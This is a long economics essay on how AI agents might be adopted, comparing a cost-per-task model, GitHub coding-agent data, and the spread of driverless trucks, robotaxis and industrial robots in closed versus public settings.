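One example from Svanberg and colleagues is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have gone off makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so a camera that did all of it would save about $14,000 a year. They put the engineering cost of a typical system at $1,765,000, plus $242,840 a year for maintenance.

Such a system saves money only above its "minimum viable scale", the amount of work at which its average cost falls to that of a person. Most firms had too little work to reach it. Only 23% of the wages that US businesses paid for vision tasks went to tasks worth automating. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. When the researchers assumed free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the 23% rose only to 49%. The share rose to 88% if a single system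 did each task for the whole economy. For about 40% of the tasks, the required accuracy was higher than any in the cost data, so those costs are extrapolations. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* adds that 80% of vision tasks could technically be automated, and attributes most of the gap between 80% and 23% to the cost of customising a system for each business.

These figures are out of date because they describe systems that each firm had to train on its own pictures. A language-model agent comes already trained, and its developer spreads the cost of training over all its customers, which is much closer to the 88% case. Svanberg and colleagues expected language to carry over between contexts better than vision does. They also expected firms to keep paying to teach a model about their own products, which adds to the cost of connecting it to their systems.

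### A rule for one task

The same reasoning gives a rule for an agent:

gain per task = W − m − c − (1 − p) × (qL + (1 − q)r) − F/N

Handing a task to an agent saves the deployer labour worth W but costs m for the model and c for checking. The agent succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the mistake passes the checks with probability q and causes a loss L. Otherwise, someone notices the mistake and redoes the work at a cost of r. Adoption also has a fixed cost F, shared across N tasks. Handing over the task is worthwhile if W exceeds the expected total of these costs, including the task's share of F.

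The three examples below are invented, and the amounts are in dollars.

| | Back office | Same firm, facing the public | Refundable personal purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour saved (W) | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Model cost (m) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Checking cost (c) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of success (p) | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that a failure is uncaught (q) | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Loss from an uncaught error (L) | 100 | 400 | 20 |
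| Cost of redoing (r) | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Gain per task before fixed cost | 15.70 | −3.50 | 7.75 |
| Fixed cost (F) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

In the back office, an agent corrects supplier records and fails on 5% of them. If 20% of failures cost $100 and the rest cost $20, the average failure costs $36, or $1.80 per task when spread over all tasks. That leaves a gain of $15.70 per task, so the firm recovers its $100,000 after about 6,370 tasks. This takes about ten months at 30 tasks per working day, but about twelve years at ten tasks a week.

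The firm then lets the agent answer customers about similar records. The agent fails more often because strangers phrase requests in ways nobody planned for. More errors also go uncaught, because some customers accept a wrong answer without complaining. A wrong promise to a customer costs more than a wrong entry in a database. The agent now fails on one task in ten, and each failure costs $210 on average. The firm loses $3.50 per task and never recovers the fixed cost.

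In the personal purchase, a man uses an agent to order printer ink from a shop that gives refunds. The agent saves him less than it saves the firm, but a mistake costs him little and he had nothing to set up, so he gains $7.75 from the first order.

The loss in the public example depends heavily on the numbers chosen. The firm would make a small gain if the agent succeeded 92% of the time instead of 90%, and it would also gain if any one of the three changed values returned to its back-office level. Separately, the lower p, higher q and higher L would reduce the gain by $1.80, $1.20 and $3. Together they reduce it by $19.20, because they multiply one another. So a slightly better model, or a limit on what the agent may promise, can make a public deployment profitable.

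L also has to be the loss the deployer itself bears. If customers absorbed $300 of the $400, the firm would gain $11.50 per task and go ahead, while its customers lost an average of $15 per task.

### What the setting changes

The value of the labour and the cost of running the model depend almost entirely on the task. The cost of checking the work mostly does too. Automatic tests can check code in seconds, whereas someone who checks a summary of a contract has to read the contract. The setting mainly affects p, q and L, as in the second example. It also affects r, since a firm with good backups can redo work cheaply. N depends on the deployer, and F depends on both the deployer and the task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), a study of vision tasks, rates their complexity partly by how many categories a system has to tell apart, which can be 500 for a system that helps zoologists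 classify species.

The setting must make some difference, because the first two examples are nearly the same work and only one of them is worthwhile. A more defensible version of the view is that the setting matters only through its effect on the values in the rule, and that those values vary more between tasks than between settings.

Two more invented cases show how the task, rather than the setting, could decide whether an agent saves a firm money. Suppose the back-office agent pays invoices, and an uncaught error costs $5,000 instead of $100. The firm then loses $33.30 per task, even though the setting is closed. Now suppose an agent on a public website answers questions about opening hours, which saves $4 of staff time per question and costs $0.10 to run. Nobody checks the answers, one in ten is wrong, and a wrong answer costs the firm $5. The firm gains $3.40 per question in an open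 setting.

The rule's weakness is that a deployer can't know q in advance. A firm learns how many errors got past its checks only when the losses appear, and it may never learn about some of them. A cautious firm will assume q is high wherever strangers are involved, even if it is actually low. This caution would delay public deployments that would have been profitable, which is a point in favour of the closed-first view.

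### Coding agents in private and public repositories

Software allows a rough test, because agents do similar work in private and public repositories. A repository holds a project's code and its history. On GitHub, a code-hosting platform, only people with permission can see a private repository, while anyone can read a public one. People usually propose a change by opening a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge or reject.

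A public repository is only partly an open setting. Strangers can write bug reports and proposals that an agent reads, but the maintainers control what enters the code and can restore an earlier version. The comparison therefore tests whether outside text keeps agents away, but it is weaker evidence about settings where nobody can undo a mistake.

Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of GitHub pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to the company's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) puts the September count at 110 million, roughly six times March's. These totals generally combine public and private repositories, so they don't show where agents spread first. They are also minimums, because they count only the agents that GitHub can detect.

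Researchers can study public repositories directly. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues looked for traces that coding agents leave behind, such as configuration files and signatures on commits (saved changes to the code), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026). By early April 2026, they found traces in 72% to 76% of 12,794 public projects created since the end of August 2025, and in 26% to 33% of 127,670 older ones. Their previous study, *Agentic Much?* (2026), had found traces in 22% to 29% of almost the same set of older projects.

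Agents were in most new public projects of any size at a time when they started only about a sixth of all pull requests on GitHub. These shares measure different things, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but together they are hard to reconcile with agents settling into private code first and reaching public code much later. Growth figures suggest the same. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that public open-source contributions more than doubled in a year, while commits of all kinds rose about 2.7 times.

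Ownership also made little difference among new public projects. Robbes and colleagues found agent files in 63% of Microsoft's 52 new repositories and 75% of Amazon's 24, compared with 60% of the whole sample. Among older projects, Microsoft's rate had been about twice the average. A single developer created more repositories with agent traces during the study than Microsoft did.

The range of 72% to 76% may overstate how common agents are in public code. The sample includes only projects with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and agents make both thresholds easy to reach. Many of the new projects are themselves tools for AI agents, and their makers are unusually keen users. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) checked 22,854 popular and active public repositories in October 2026 and found instruction files for agents in about 26% of them. But all these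 methods miss agents that leave no trace, and Robbes and colleagues suspect there are many.

Counts for a single product can be even less reliable. Amplifying's *Muse Code* (2026), a profile of Meta's coding agent, sampled 100 public commits that credited the agent, and 83 of them came from one repository.

### How much the task explains

If the task decides, agents should do much better at some kinds of change than at others within the same setting, and in public repositories they do. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that maintainers merged 84% of agents' pull requests for routine upkeep and 82% of those for documentation, but 66% of those that added features and 55% of those meant to speed up a program. Agents may be better at documentation, or maintainers may review it less strictly.

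The project also matters, even within one kind of work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked only at fixes for slow programs, the type with the lowest acceptance. Maintainers accepted 37% of them in repositories where the agent was new, and 70% in repositories that had merged at least 20 of its pull requests. That 33-point gap is slightly larger than the 29-point gap between the kinds of work with the highest and lowest acceptance. Maintainers who have merged a lot of an agent's work may have learned how to use it, or they may have been more willing from the start. Learning to use an agent is part of the fixed cost of adoption, so the first explanation fits the rule well.

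Acceptance rates also differ between agents. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives averages of 83% for OpenAI's Codex and 45% for GitHub's Copilot. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* puts Copilot at 68%, so the size of this gap depends a lot on the sample and method.

The value of p also depends partly on the user, which neither the task nor the setting captures. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, without separating private from public projects. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a success confirmed in the record, for example by passing tests, 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Knowledge of the particular task made a bigger difference. Across all kinds of session, people whom the classifier rated as novices at the task succeeded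 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with intermediate or better knowledge.

Public and private repositories differ most clearly in who bears the burden of checking code. In a company, the firm that saves the programmer's time also pays the reviewer. In a public project, a stranger can have an agent write a pull request for a few cents and leave the maintainers to check it, so the stranger gains even when the two sides together lose. *GitHub's 36M New Developers in 2025 Signals Open Source Growing Pains Ahead* (Hiller, 2026) summarises a GitHub analysis that describes low-quality, automatically generated pull requests taking up maintainers' time. The work of checking has probably grown, since Rojas reports that 87% of agents' pull requests in September changed several files, compared with 79% of other pull requests.

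Maintainers don't always check agents' work. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) covers 33,596 agent pull requests to public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025, well before the surge of 2026. Only 39.7% of them received a review or comment from any account other than the author's. When people do review agents' work, they tend to be stricter or to find more wrong with it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which maintainers merged agents' pull requests less often than human ones in the same projects. In one of them, the same developers submitted both kinds.

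Coding therefore supports the weaker version of the view. Agents spread quickly in public code as well as across GitHub as a whole, and how often maintainers accepted a change depended heavily on its type. But acceptance depended about as much on the project's history with agents, and public projects have a problem with checking contributions that companies can avoid. Software is also the case most favorable to the view.

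### The objection that firms adopt whole workflows

Much of the criticism of the task-based approach is about its use of the single task as the unit of analysis. Firms rarely hand over one isolated task. They reorganise a process and give an agent several consecutive steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, in which AI can do several in a row as a "chain" and a person checks only the output of the last one. If the check fails, the AI tries the whole chain again.

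One of their examples has three steps, with costs in units of a worker's time:

1. The first step takes a person 25 units. AI almost always gets it right, but prompting and checking it also takes 25 units per attempt.
2. The second takes a person 6 units. AI succeeds only 30% of the time, and each attempt takes 3.5 units of prompting and checking, so getting it right with AI costs about 11.7.
3. The third takes a person 8 units. AI succeeds 90% of the time at 4 units per attempt, or about 4.4 in total.

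If the firm gives each step to whoever does it at lower cost, a person does the first two steps, AI does the third and the total cost is 35.4. If AI does all three, it gets everything right only 26% of the time (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), but each attempt needs just one final check, which costs 4, so the expected total is 15.6. The firm should therefore give AI the second step, even though AI gets it right only 30% of the time, because having a person do it would add another check.

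In the model, the order of the steps also matters. A process may use no AI if the steps that suit AI are scattered among the others, even though the same steps can form a chain when they are side by side. Demirer and colleagues compared documented business processes and occupations with data on what people use Claude for. Steps done by AI were next to one another far more often than chance would produce, and the same kind of step was more likely to be done by AI when its neighbours were. For the occupations, a language model supplied the order of the steps, but results were similar for processes that practitioners had put in order.

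Defenders of the task view can reply that a chain is just a larger task. Demirer and colleagues themselves call it a single composite task, and the rule applies to it without any change: W covers all the steps, the deployer pays c once, and p is the chance that every step succeeds. (As errors over many steps tend to cluster, multiplying the individual chances together may understate p.)

The reply works, but uncaught errors make chains less attractive than they are in the model, where the final check catches every failure. Three of the invented back-office tasks in a row gain $47.10 if done separately. Done as a chain with one check, where redoing all three after a caught failure costs $60, they gain $46.80, so chaining is not worth it. If the agent's success rate on each task rises from 95% to 99%, the chain gains $54.48 and the separate tasks gain $51.42. A small improvement in reliability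 can therefore lead a firm to switch from single tasks to whole runs of work at once, and Demirer and colleagues expect adoption to jump in this way.

The size of the task still depends partly on the setting. An insurer controls every step between receiving a claim and updating its records, so it can remove the checks along the way. A person who asks an agent to replace a broken washing machine depends on a shop, a bank and a delivery company, and any of them may stop the agent and ask for its owner. Agents could spread at home and at work at about the same time for short, easily checked tasks, but first inside organisations for tasks with many steps.

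## What driverless vehicles did in mines, on highways and in cities

Much of the appeal of the idea that agents will become common in closed workplaces first comes from driverless vehicles. People who make the comparison usually claim that these vehicles worked on closed sites before they worked on public roads, that their use on closed sites led to their use on public roads, and that closed use stayed larger. The dates support the first claim. There is little sign that use in mines led to use on city streets, and whether closed use stayed larger depends on the measure.

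### The operational design domain

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which engineers have designed an automated vehicle to operate. The engineering body SAE International defines the term in its J3016 standard, and its list of conditions includes geography, weather, time of day and the features of the road and its traffic. The domain of one city's robotaxis (driverless taxis) might be 60 square miles of mapped streets in any weather except snow. When it snows, the operator should take them off the road.

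Developers have to make the case for safety one domain at a time. Kodiak AI (2026), an American developer of driverless trucks, uses a single AI system in all its trucks but writes a separate safety case for each operating environment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system can operate safely. The same software can therefore be ready for one road but not another.

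That argument is much easier to make for a mine, because one owner decides who enters, what they drive and where the roads run, and trains everyone who works there. Walker's *Autonomy Gradually Gains Momentum* describes the systems of the two main Western suppliers, Caterpillar and Komatsu. Software plots every haul route in advance from satellite positions and gives each truck its path. When a truck is full, the loader operator presses a key and the system sends it off. Komatsu's system also tracks the vehicles that people drive, and if a truck's sensors detect a person or another vehicle in the haulage area, the truck stops at once.

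In a mine, stopping is a good response to almost any surprise because it delays production by only a few minutes. On a city street, a stopped car blocks traffic, which is usually a nuisance but occasionally more serious. A forty-tonne truck that stops in a highway lane can cause a crash. A vehicle therefore has fewer safe ways to respond to surprises on a highway, even though they are rarer there than on city streets.

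### Mines and ports

Ports used driverless vehicles before mines did. A container terminal in Rotterdam introduced driverless carriers in 1993. The carriers navigated by transponders buried in the ground, in an area the operator kept clear of people, and were closer to fixed automation than to anything like an agent. Shanghai's Yangshan port opened a much larger automated terminal in 2017, also on a site laid out for the machines.

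Komatsu, a Japanese equipment maker, began looking into driverless haulage in the 1970s. It ran its first major trial at an Australian coal mine in 1995. According to Walker, its system could then manage no more than four trucks. In December 2005 it started testing five trucks at a Chilean copper mine owned by the state company Codelco. Commercial use began in January 2008 with 11 trucks at another Codelco mine, and the mining company Rio Tinto followed in Western Australia late that year. Komatsu says Rio Tinto's controllers run the trucks from Perth, about 1,500 km away.

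Growth was slow after that. Rio Tinto aimed to have 150 driverless trucks in the region by 2015, according to Walker. In 2018 Komatsu, which supplied that programme, counted just over 100 across all its customers, at six mines. It commissioned its 1,000th in April 2026, at a gold mine in Nevada (Komatsu, 2026). Komatsu took ten years to reach the first hundred and about eight to add the next nine hundred.

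Mining Technology published worldwide counts by the research firm GlobalData, which cover all manufacturers:

| | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 562 | 2,090 |
| Australia | 927 | 1,024 |
| Canada | not given | 344 |
| Chile | not given | 208 |
| World | 2,080 | 3,832 |

China accounted for 87% of the trucks added that year. In the rest of the world the total rose by only 15%, from 1,518 to 1,742. The boom in driverless mining is therefore recent and mostly Chinese, and it came 17 years after the first commercial use. GlobalData's forecast of close to 5,000 trucks by the end of 2030 looks far too low, because it would mean adding little more than 200 a year after mines added 1,752 in a single year.

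Driverless trucks have saved mines a moderate amount of money. Komatsu says they cut the unit cost of loading and hauling by more than 15%. Pitts (2026), in the mining trade press, reports Rio Tinto's estimate that in 2018 its driverless trucks ran about 700 hours more than ordinary ones and cost about 15% less. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and they may partly describe the same mines, since Rio Tinto was Komatsu's largest early customer.

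### Highways

Developers of autonomous trucks seemed close to success for years, but many of their companies failed in the early 2020s (Paxton, 2026, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*), even though driving a known highway route looks easy to automate.

Aurora, the leading American developer of driverless trucks, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. By December it had ten driverless trucks. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) describes a route of more than 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix, far longer than the law lets one driver cover without a rest. The company cut the fleet back in early 2026 to free trucks for testing new routes and to prepare new hardware. Its trucks had an observer in the cab at a partner's request. Aurora promised in its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that a new truck model would run without the observer,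 and those trucks started work in July.

In its second-quarter results, Aurora (2026) said it could put "hundreds" of driverless trucks on the road by the end of the year. The target is 200, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report. Aurora lost $270 million that quarter on revenue of $2 million. It expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year at a little over $2 a mile. The business therefore depends on each truck covering close to 200,000 miles a year, roughly twice what one long-haul driver manages.

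In December 2024, Kodiak began a commercial driverless service in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico, where its trucks haul sand to wells on private roads for Atlas Energy Solutions. It had 35 driverless trucks there by the middle of 2026. Atlas plans to move onto public roads in early 2027 and to have 100 driverless trucks by the middle of that year, according to The Trucker's *Truckers may soon share highways with 100 driverless rigs*.

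Kodiak also planned to start a driverless long-haul service by the end of 2026, but had not yet launched it by 1 December (Fisher, 2026, *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight*). It tracks its progress by the share of the claims and evidence in its highway safety case that are materially complete. By its own count, that share rose from 84% in February to 93% at the end of August, though the last few points may take longest.

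### Cities

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 and turned it into a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. The project's engineers tested on public roads from the beginning, with a person ready to take over. In October 2020 Waymo opened rides with nobody in the driver's seat to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. It began charging for them across San Francisco in 2023 and dropped the waiting list there in 2024.

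Waymo's robotaxi service reached 14 cities on 1 September 2026, when it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Only a limited group could ride at first. Six weeks later, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Diego or Tampa could download the app and order a car.

Waymo has about 4,000 cars, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). A city-by-city Bloomberg table, reproduced in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), gives a similar total of at least 3,800 at the start of September. Unnamed people familiar with the company's plans say it wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to KSL's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. Meeting the first target would mean doubling the fleet in ten weeks, which would be hard.

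California publishes the best data on use. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier. That is about one ride that month for every 26 of the state's roughly 39 million residents.

Other parts of the same data are less flattering:

- Rides in the third quarter as a whole fell 3% from the second. July and August were weak, and Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months.
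- Cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their miles, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown ahead of demand, or that Waymo was positioning cars for new areas.
- Remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times, about four times per 100 rides. The rate per mile didn't change between the two quarters.

Waymo reported 201 collisions in the quarter, down from 291 in the previous one, even though its cars drove 18% more miles. The count includes any contact, however minor.

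### Why mines were slow and robotaxis were fast

Each mine paid its own fixed cost to adopt driverless trucks. Walker writes that most of the early systems were in new pits because a working mine has to redesign its operation around the trucks. Freeport-McMoRan, a copper company, began converting its Bagdad mine in Arizona in 2023. By Pitts's account, it widened the roads, built a command centre, upgraded the communications network and set aside a zone for the driverless trucks. The conversion took over two years, and all 33 driverless trucks were running by August 2025, while seven trucks with drivers kept working in a separate area. The company also found new work for more than 200 drivers.

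Mixed traffic and old equipment added to the delay. Komatsu did not prove a kit for converting existing trucks until September 2017, nearly ten years after its first commercial sale. In 2018 it was still planning the functions that would let its driverless trucks work safely alongside any manufacturer's trucks with drivers. Until those functions were ready, a mine that wanted to change gradually had to keep the two kinds of truck apart. Komatsu had also limited its trucks' speed for safety, which reduced the gain over a skilled driver. And it had few mining companies to sell to and had to persuade them one at a time. Pitts attributes the faster growth since then to higher labour costs, stricter safety requirements and emissions targets.

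Waymo paid most of its fixed cost once, over the eleven years before its public launch. It still has to map each new city, build depots and obtain permits, but it uses the same driving system in each one, and passengers need only an app. Waymo also decides how many cars to run, whereas Komatsu needed a customer. In the last week of October 2026, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five metropolitan areas (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The areas in Bloomberg's September table total at least 1,590 square miles, so this was an increase of up to a sixth in a week.

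Funding helped robotaxis grow a great deal. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors and borrowed another $5 billion in 2026. Almost no mine could justify spending that much on its own trucks, and few investors would back a company that had nothing to show after a decade. Robotaxis grew quickly only after a long period of almost no growth.

### Earlier, but not a stepping stone

| Setting | Start of commercial driverless use | Recent count |
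|---|---|---|
| Mines | January 2008 | 3,832 trucks worldwide (July 2025) |
| City streets | October 2020 (open to the public) | 4,000 cars, Waymo only (October 2026) |
| Private oilfield roads | December 2024 | 35 trucks, Kodiak only (mid-2026) |
| Highways | Spring 2025 | 10 trucks, Aurora only (December 2025); 200 planned for the end of 2026 |

Driverless vehicles came into use on closed sites before public roads. They began operating in mines more than 12 years before city streets, and in ports 27 years before. For long-haul trucks, though, driverless service in an oilfield began only a few months before service on a highway, and different companies ran the two services.

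The claim that closed use led to open use is much weaker. If it were true, technology, firms or staff should have moved from mines to streets, but they have mostly moved the other way. Neither Komatsu nor Caterpillar runs robotaxis. Their mining trucks followed planned routes under central control, which is little help in predicting whether a cyclist will turn left.

The people came from elsewhere too. Chris Urmson, who runs Aurora, worked on Carnegie Mellon University's winning entry in the US military's 2007 contest for driverless cars and then led Google's project. Don Burnette, who founded Kodiak, also worked on Google's cars. So did Anthony Levandowski, whose company Pronto now sells a driving system to quarries. In this case a closed industry is buying technology from people who learned their trade on public roads. *AUTONOMOUS QUARRY HAULAGE in high demand* (Gehm, 2025) describes a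 Komatsu truck fitted with Pronto's system, and the building-materials company Heidelberg Materials has agreed to use the system on more than 100 trucks.

Aurora made the same move, starting on highways and then taking a contract to haul sand in the Permian Basin. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports that the 30 trucks are to run for up to 20 hours a day and use public roads, whereas Atlas had planned in 2024 to stay on private ones.

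Kodiak is the best evidence for the opposite view. Its highway safety case builds on the one it completed for the oilfield, and Kodiak says data from the oilfield trucks is speeding up its highway work. But it had been carrying freight on Texas highways with a safety driver since 2019, and the oilfield was where it could first remove the driver. That role is important, though narrower than the one people usually give to closed sites. Removing the driver is also the part of the vehicle story most similar to removing approval steps from an agent.

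Private test grounds also mattered. The 2007 contest took place on a former air force base, and Waymo practised awkward situations on another. Nobody depended on the work done at these sites, so they are evidence for the value of closed testing but provide little evidence about closed workplaces.

Whether driverless vehicles remained more common in closed sites than in public settings depends on which vehicles are counted. If mines kept adding driverless trucks at the 2024–25 rate, they had about 6,000 in October 2026, 50% more than Waymo's 4,000 cars. Baidu and Pony.ai also run robotaxis in Chinese cities, which narrows the gap, and Waymo's planned expansion would close it within months. Waymo's fleet is already more than twice as large as the 2025 count of driverless mining trucks outside China.

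Driverless vehicles serve far more people in cities than in mines, where the trucks carry no passengers, but they do a larger share of the work in mines. Freeport planned to retire the last trucks with drivers at its Bagdad mine at the end of 2025, leaving all the hauling to driverless trucks, while Waymo still provides only a tiny share of the travel in any city.

### Which causes carry over to software agents

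Adapting an existing workplace for AI agents has a cost, as rebuilding a mine for driverless vehicles does. An insurer with a thirty-year-old claims database is like a working mine, while a start-up that builds its procedures around agents from its first day is like a new pit. An organisation that controls its own setting can make agents safe there, but preparing it may take years. This counts against any version of the closed-first view that expects large, established companies to move quickly.

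Like driverless vehicles, agents also have to be shown reliable separately in each domain. A firm that trusts an agent to correct addresses has learned little about whether the same model can settle a legal dispute. Agents may also keep needing human help as their use grows. Waymo's remote staff stepped in at the same rate per mile as the company grew, so the number of interventions rose with the miles driven. An agent that needs a person once in every 200 tasks needs help five times a day at a thousand daily tasks, but 5,000 times a day at a million, which would take a whole department.

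Whether an agent can stop safely depends on the task. An agent that drafts a payment can pause before sending it, just as a mining truck can stop when it meets a pedestrian, but an agent halfway through moving a live database to a new system may do more damage by stopping than by finishing. Work like the database move should come late, even inside a company that controls everything around it.

Waymo needed almost six years to expand from Phoenix to 14 cities, and each new city required cars, depots and permits. Software can reach every city on the same day, so closed workplaces' lead over public settings, which lasted twelve years with driverless vehicles, could last a few months with software.

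A mining truck and a robotaxi have different makers and different software, so experience with one did little for the other. But a company's coding agent and a consumer's shopping agent may run on the same language model, and when the developer improves the model, both agents improve. Use in closed settings is therefore more likely to lead to use in open ones for agents than it was for vehicles.

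Strangers also have more to gain from interfering with AI agents than with robotaxis, which is another reason to expect agents to spread in closed settings first. Nearly everyone a robotaxi meets wants to avoid a collision with it, and the people who sometimes block the cars for fun or in protest gain little. A stranger who misleads an agent that holds a payment card can take the money, and can try the same trick on a million other agents within hours.

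## How industrial robots spread, and why they mostly stayed in factories

Developers of driverless cars had to make them cope with existing streets. Makers of industrial robots mostly avoided that problem because their customers changed the workplace to suit the machine. An industrial robot is a reprogrammable arm that moves along at least three axes and can do more than one job, such as welding car bodies or stacking boxes. Factories have used these arms for 65 years, the longest record of any machine that works best where one owner controls its surroundings.

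### From one press to five million robots

General Motors installed the first robot on an assembly line in 1961, at a plant in Trenton, New Jersey, according to The Henry Ford's museum record, *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*. The Unimate was a hydraulic arm that unloaded a die-casting press but could not see the press or the part. The plant made door handles, gearshift knobs and other interior parts, and the robot followed step-by-step commands stored on a magnetic drum, according to Assembly Magazine.

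The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, collects counts from nearly all robot manufacturers. The IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that the number of working robots reached 5 million in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025.

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
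|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |
| World | over 600,000 | +11% |

China accounted for almost all of the growth. Factories elsewhere installed roughly 247,000 robots, about as many as the year before. The IFR expects 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

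Robots are also concentrated in a few industries. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) cites IFR figures showing that in China 96,400 robots went to makers of electrical goods and electronics, 78,900 to the car industry and 78,700 to metal and machinery firms, together 72% of the total. Even where robots are common, people still far outnumber them. Western Europe had 267 robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, or about one for every 37 employees (Demaitre, 2026, *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*).

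### Changing the factory instead of the robot

A robot that repeats stored movements needs every part to arrive in the same place. If a panel arrives five millimetres too far left, a human welder would move the torch without thinking, but a welding robot would weld beside the seam and do the same to every other panel that arrived that way.

Engineers solved this by controlling where the parts went. They built clamps that hold a panel in one position, feeders that turn every screw the same way up, and conveyors that stop at a fixed point. Cameras later allowed some robots to find a part and adjust, though they still work best with steady lighting and a known set of parts. The first Unimate needed little of this equipment because a die-casting press leaves each part in the same spot. Car factories had also spent decades putting work in a fixed order for people on assembly lines, so much of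 the preparation was done before the robots came.

Most manufacturers don't know how to set up a robot themselves, so they hire a system integrator, a firm that designs the work area (the "cell"), programs the robot and connects it to the other machines. In *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments*, Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues (2023) found that areas with at least one integrator were 20 to 25 percentage points more likely to be robot hubs, which are areas with far more robots than their industries would predict. Integrators may have opened offices near their customers, so this doesn't prove that they caused the adoption. In *Robot Hubs and the Use of Robotics in US Manufacturing Establishments*, Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues (2025) also found that a plant is more likely to have robots if others in its industry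 and area do, possibly because plants learn from their neighbours.

Nobody can prepare a building site in this way, because it changes every day. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2015) compared 14 industries in 17 countries. In 1993, makers of cars and other transport equipment had about 5.4 robots per million hours worked, while construction, education, mining and utilities had almost none. By 2007, transport equipment makers had added another 8.1 per million hours. Robot use grew in industries that already had robots, while industries that made up about two thirds of the economy still hardly used them.

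Robots have since moved into other workplaces. The Census Bureau's *Three Results From Recent Research on Advanced Technology Use and Automation* (2023) mentions fast-food kitchens and hospitals. Professional service robots do commercial work outside manufacturing processes. Businesses bought almost 250,000 of them in 2025, 24% more than the year before, and 117,000 of those were for transport and logistics (IFR, 2026). Many carry goods around warehouses, which are about as closed as factories.

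The robot vacuum cleaner is the large exception. The American company iRobot began selling the Roomba in 2002 and has sold tens of millions, so households have bought far more robots than factories have. Factories had robots 41 years earlier, but households overtook them in number of machines once someone found a household task in which mistakes do little harm. A Roomba that misses a patch of carpet does no damage, and its owner can see the patch. Factories still use robots more deeply, since a robot in a car plant may do nearly all of the welding, while a robot vacuum cleaner does only a small part of the housework.

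### Fences and collaborative robots

A fast robot arm that cannot detect people is dangerous to stand near. For most of the history of industrial robots, factories kept them behind fences, with gates that stopped the machine when opened. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the cell and the robot's integration into it, because an arm that is safe in one cell can kill someone in another.

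Collaborative robots, or cobots, share a space with people. Universal Robots, a Danish company, sold its first in 2008. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, allowed four methods of sharing space. A robot could stop whenever a person entered, move only while a person guided it by hand, slow down and stop as someone approached, or limit its force so that a collision would not injure anyone. A 2016 technical specification set limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body, and the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated that specification.

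That revision also changed "collaborative" from a description of the robot to a description of the whole application, meaning the arm, its tool, the part it holds and the task. An otherwise safe arm becomes dangerous when it holds a sheet of sharp metal.

A collaborative robot, or cobot, works without a fence and must not hurt anyone on contact, so it has to move more slowly and carry lighter loads. It loses some of the speed that justified buying a robot, but it takes up less floor space, and a small workshop can move it from job to job. Cobots did little to bring robots to the public, because the people next to them are usually employees the firm has trained, in a building where it has assessed the risks. A cobot is closer to an AI agent with fewer approval steps inside a company than to an agent on the open web.

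### Cheap arms and expensive systems

Robots became much cheaper without becoming common in most firms. The IFR's list prices for robots in six rich countries, which Graetz and Michaels used, roughly halved between 1990 and 2005, and fell by almost 80% after adjustment for better quality. From 1993 to 2007, the number of robots per million hours worked rose from 0.58 to 1.48 on average across the 17 countries they studied. The published version of their paper, *Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018), estimates that robots added about 0.37 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth.

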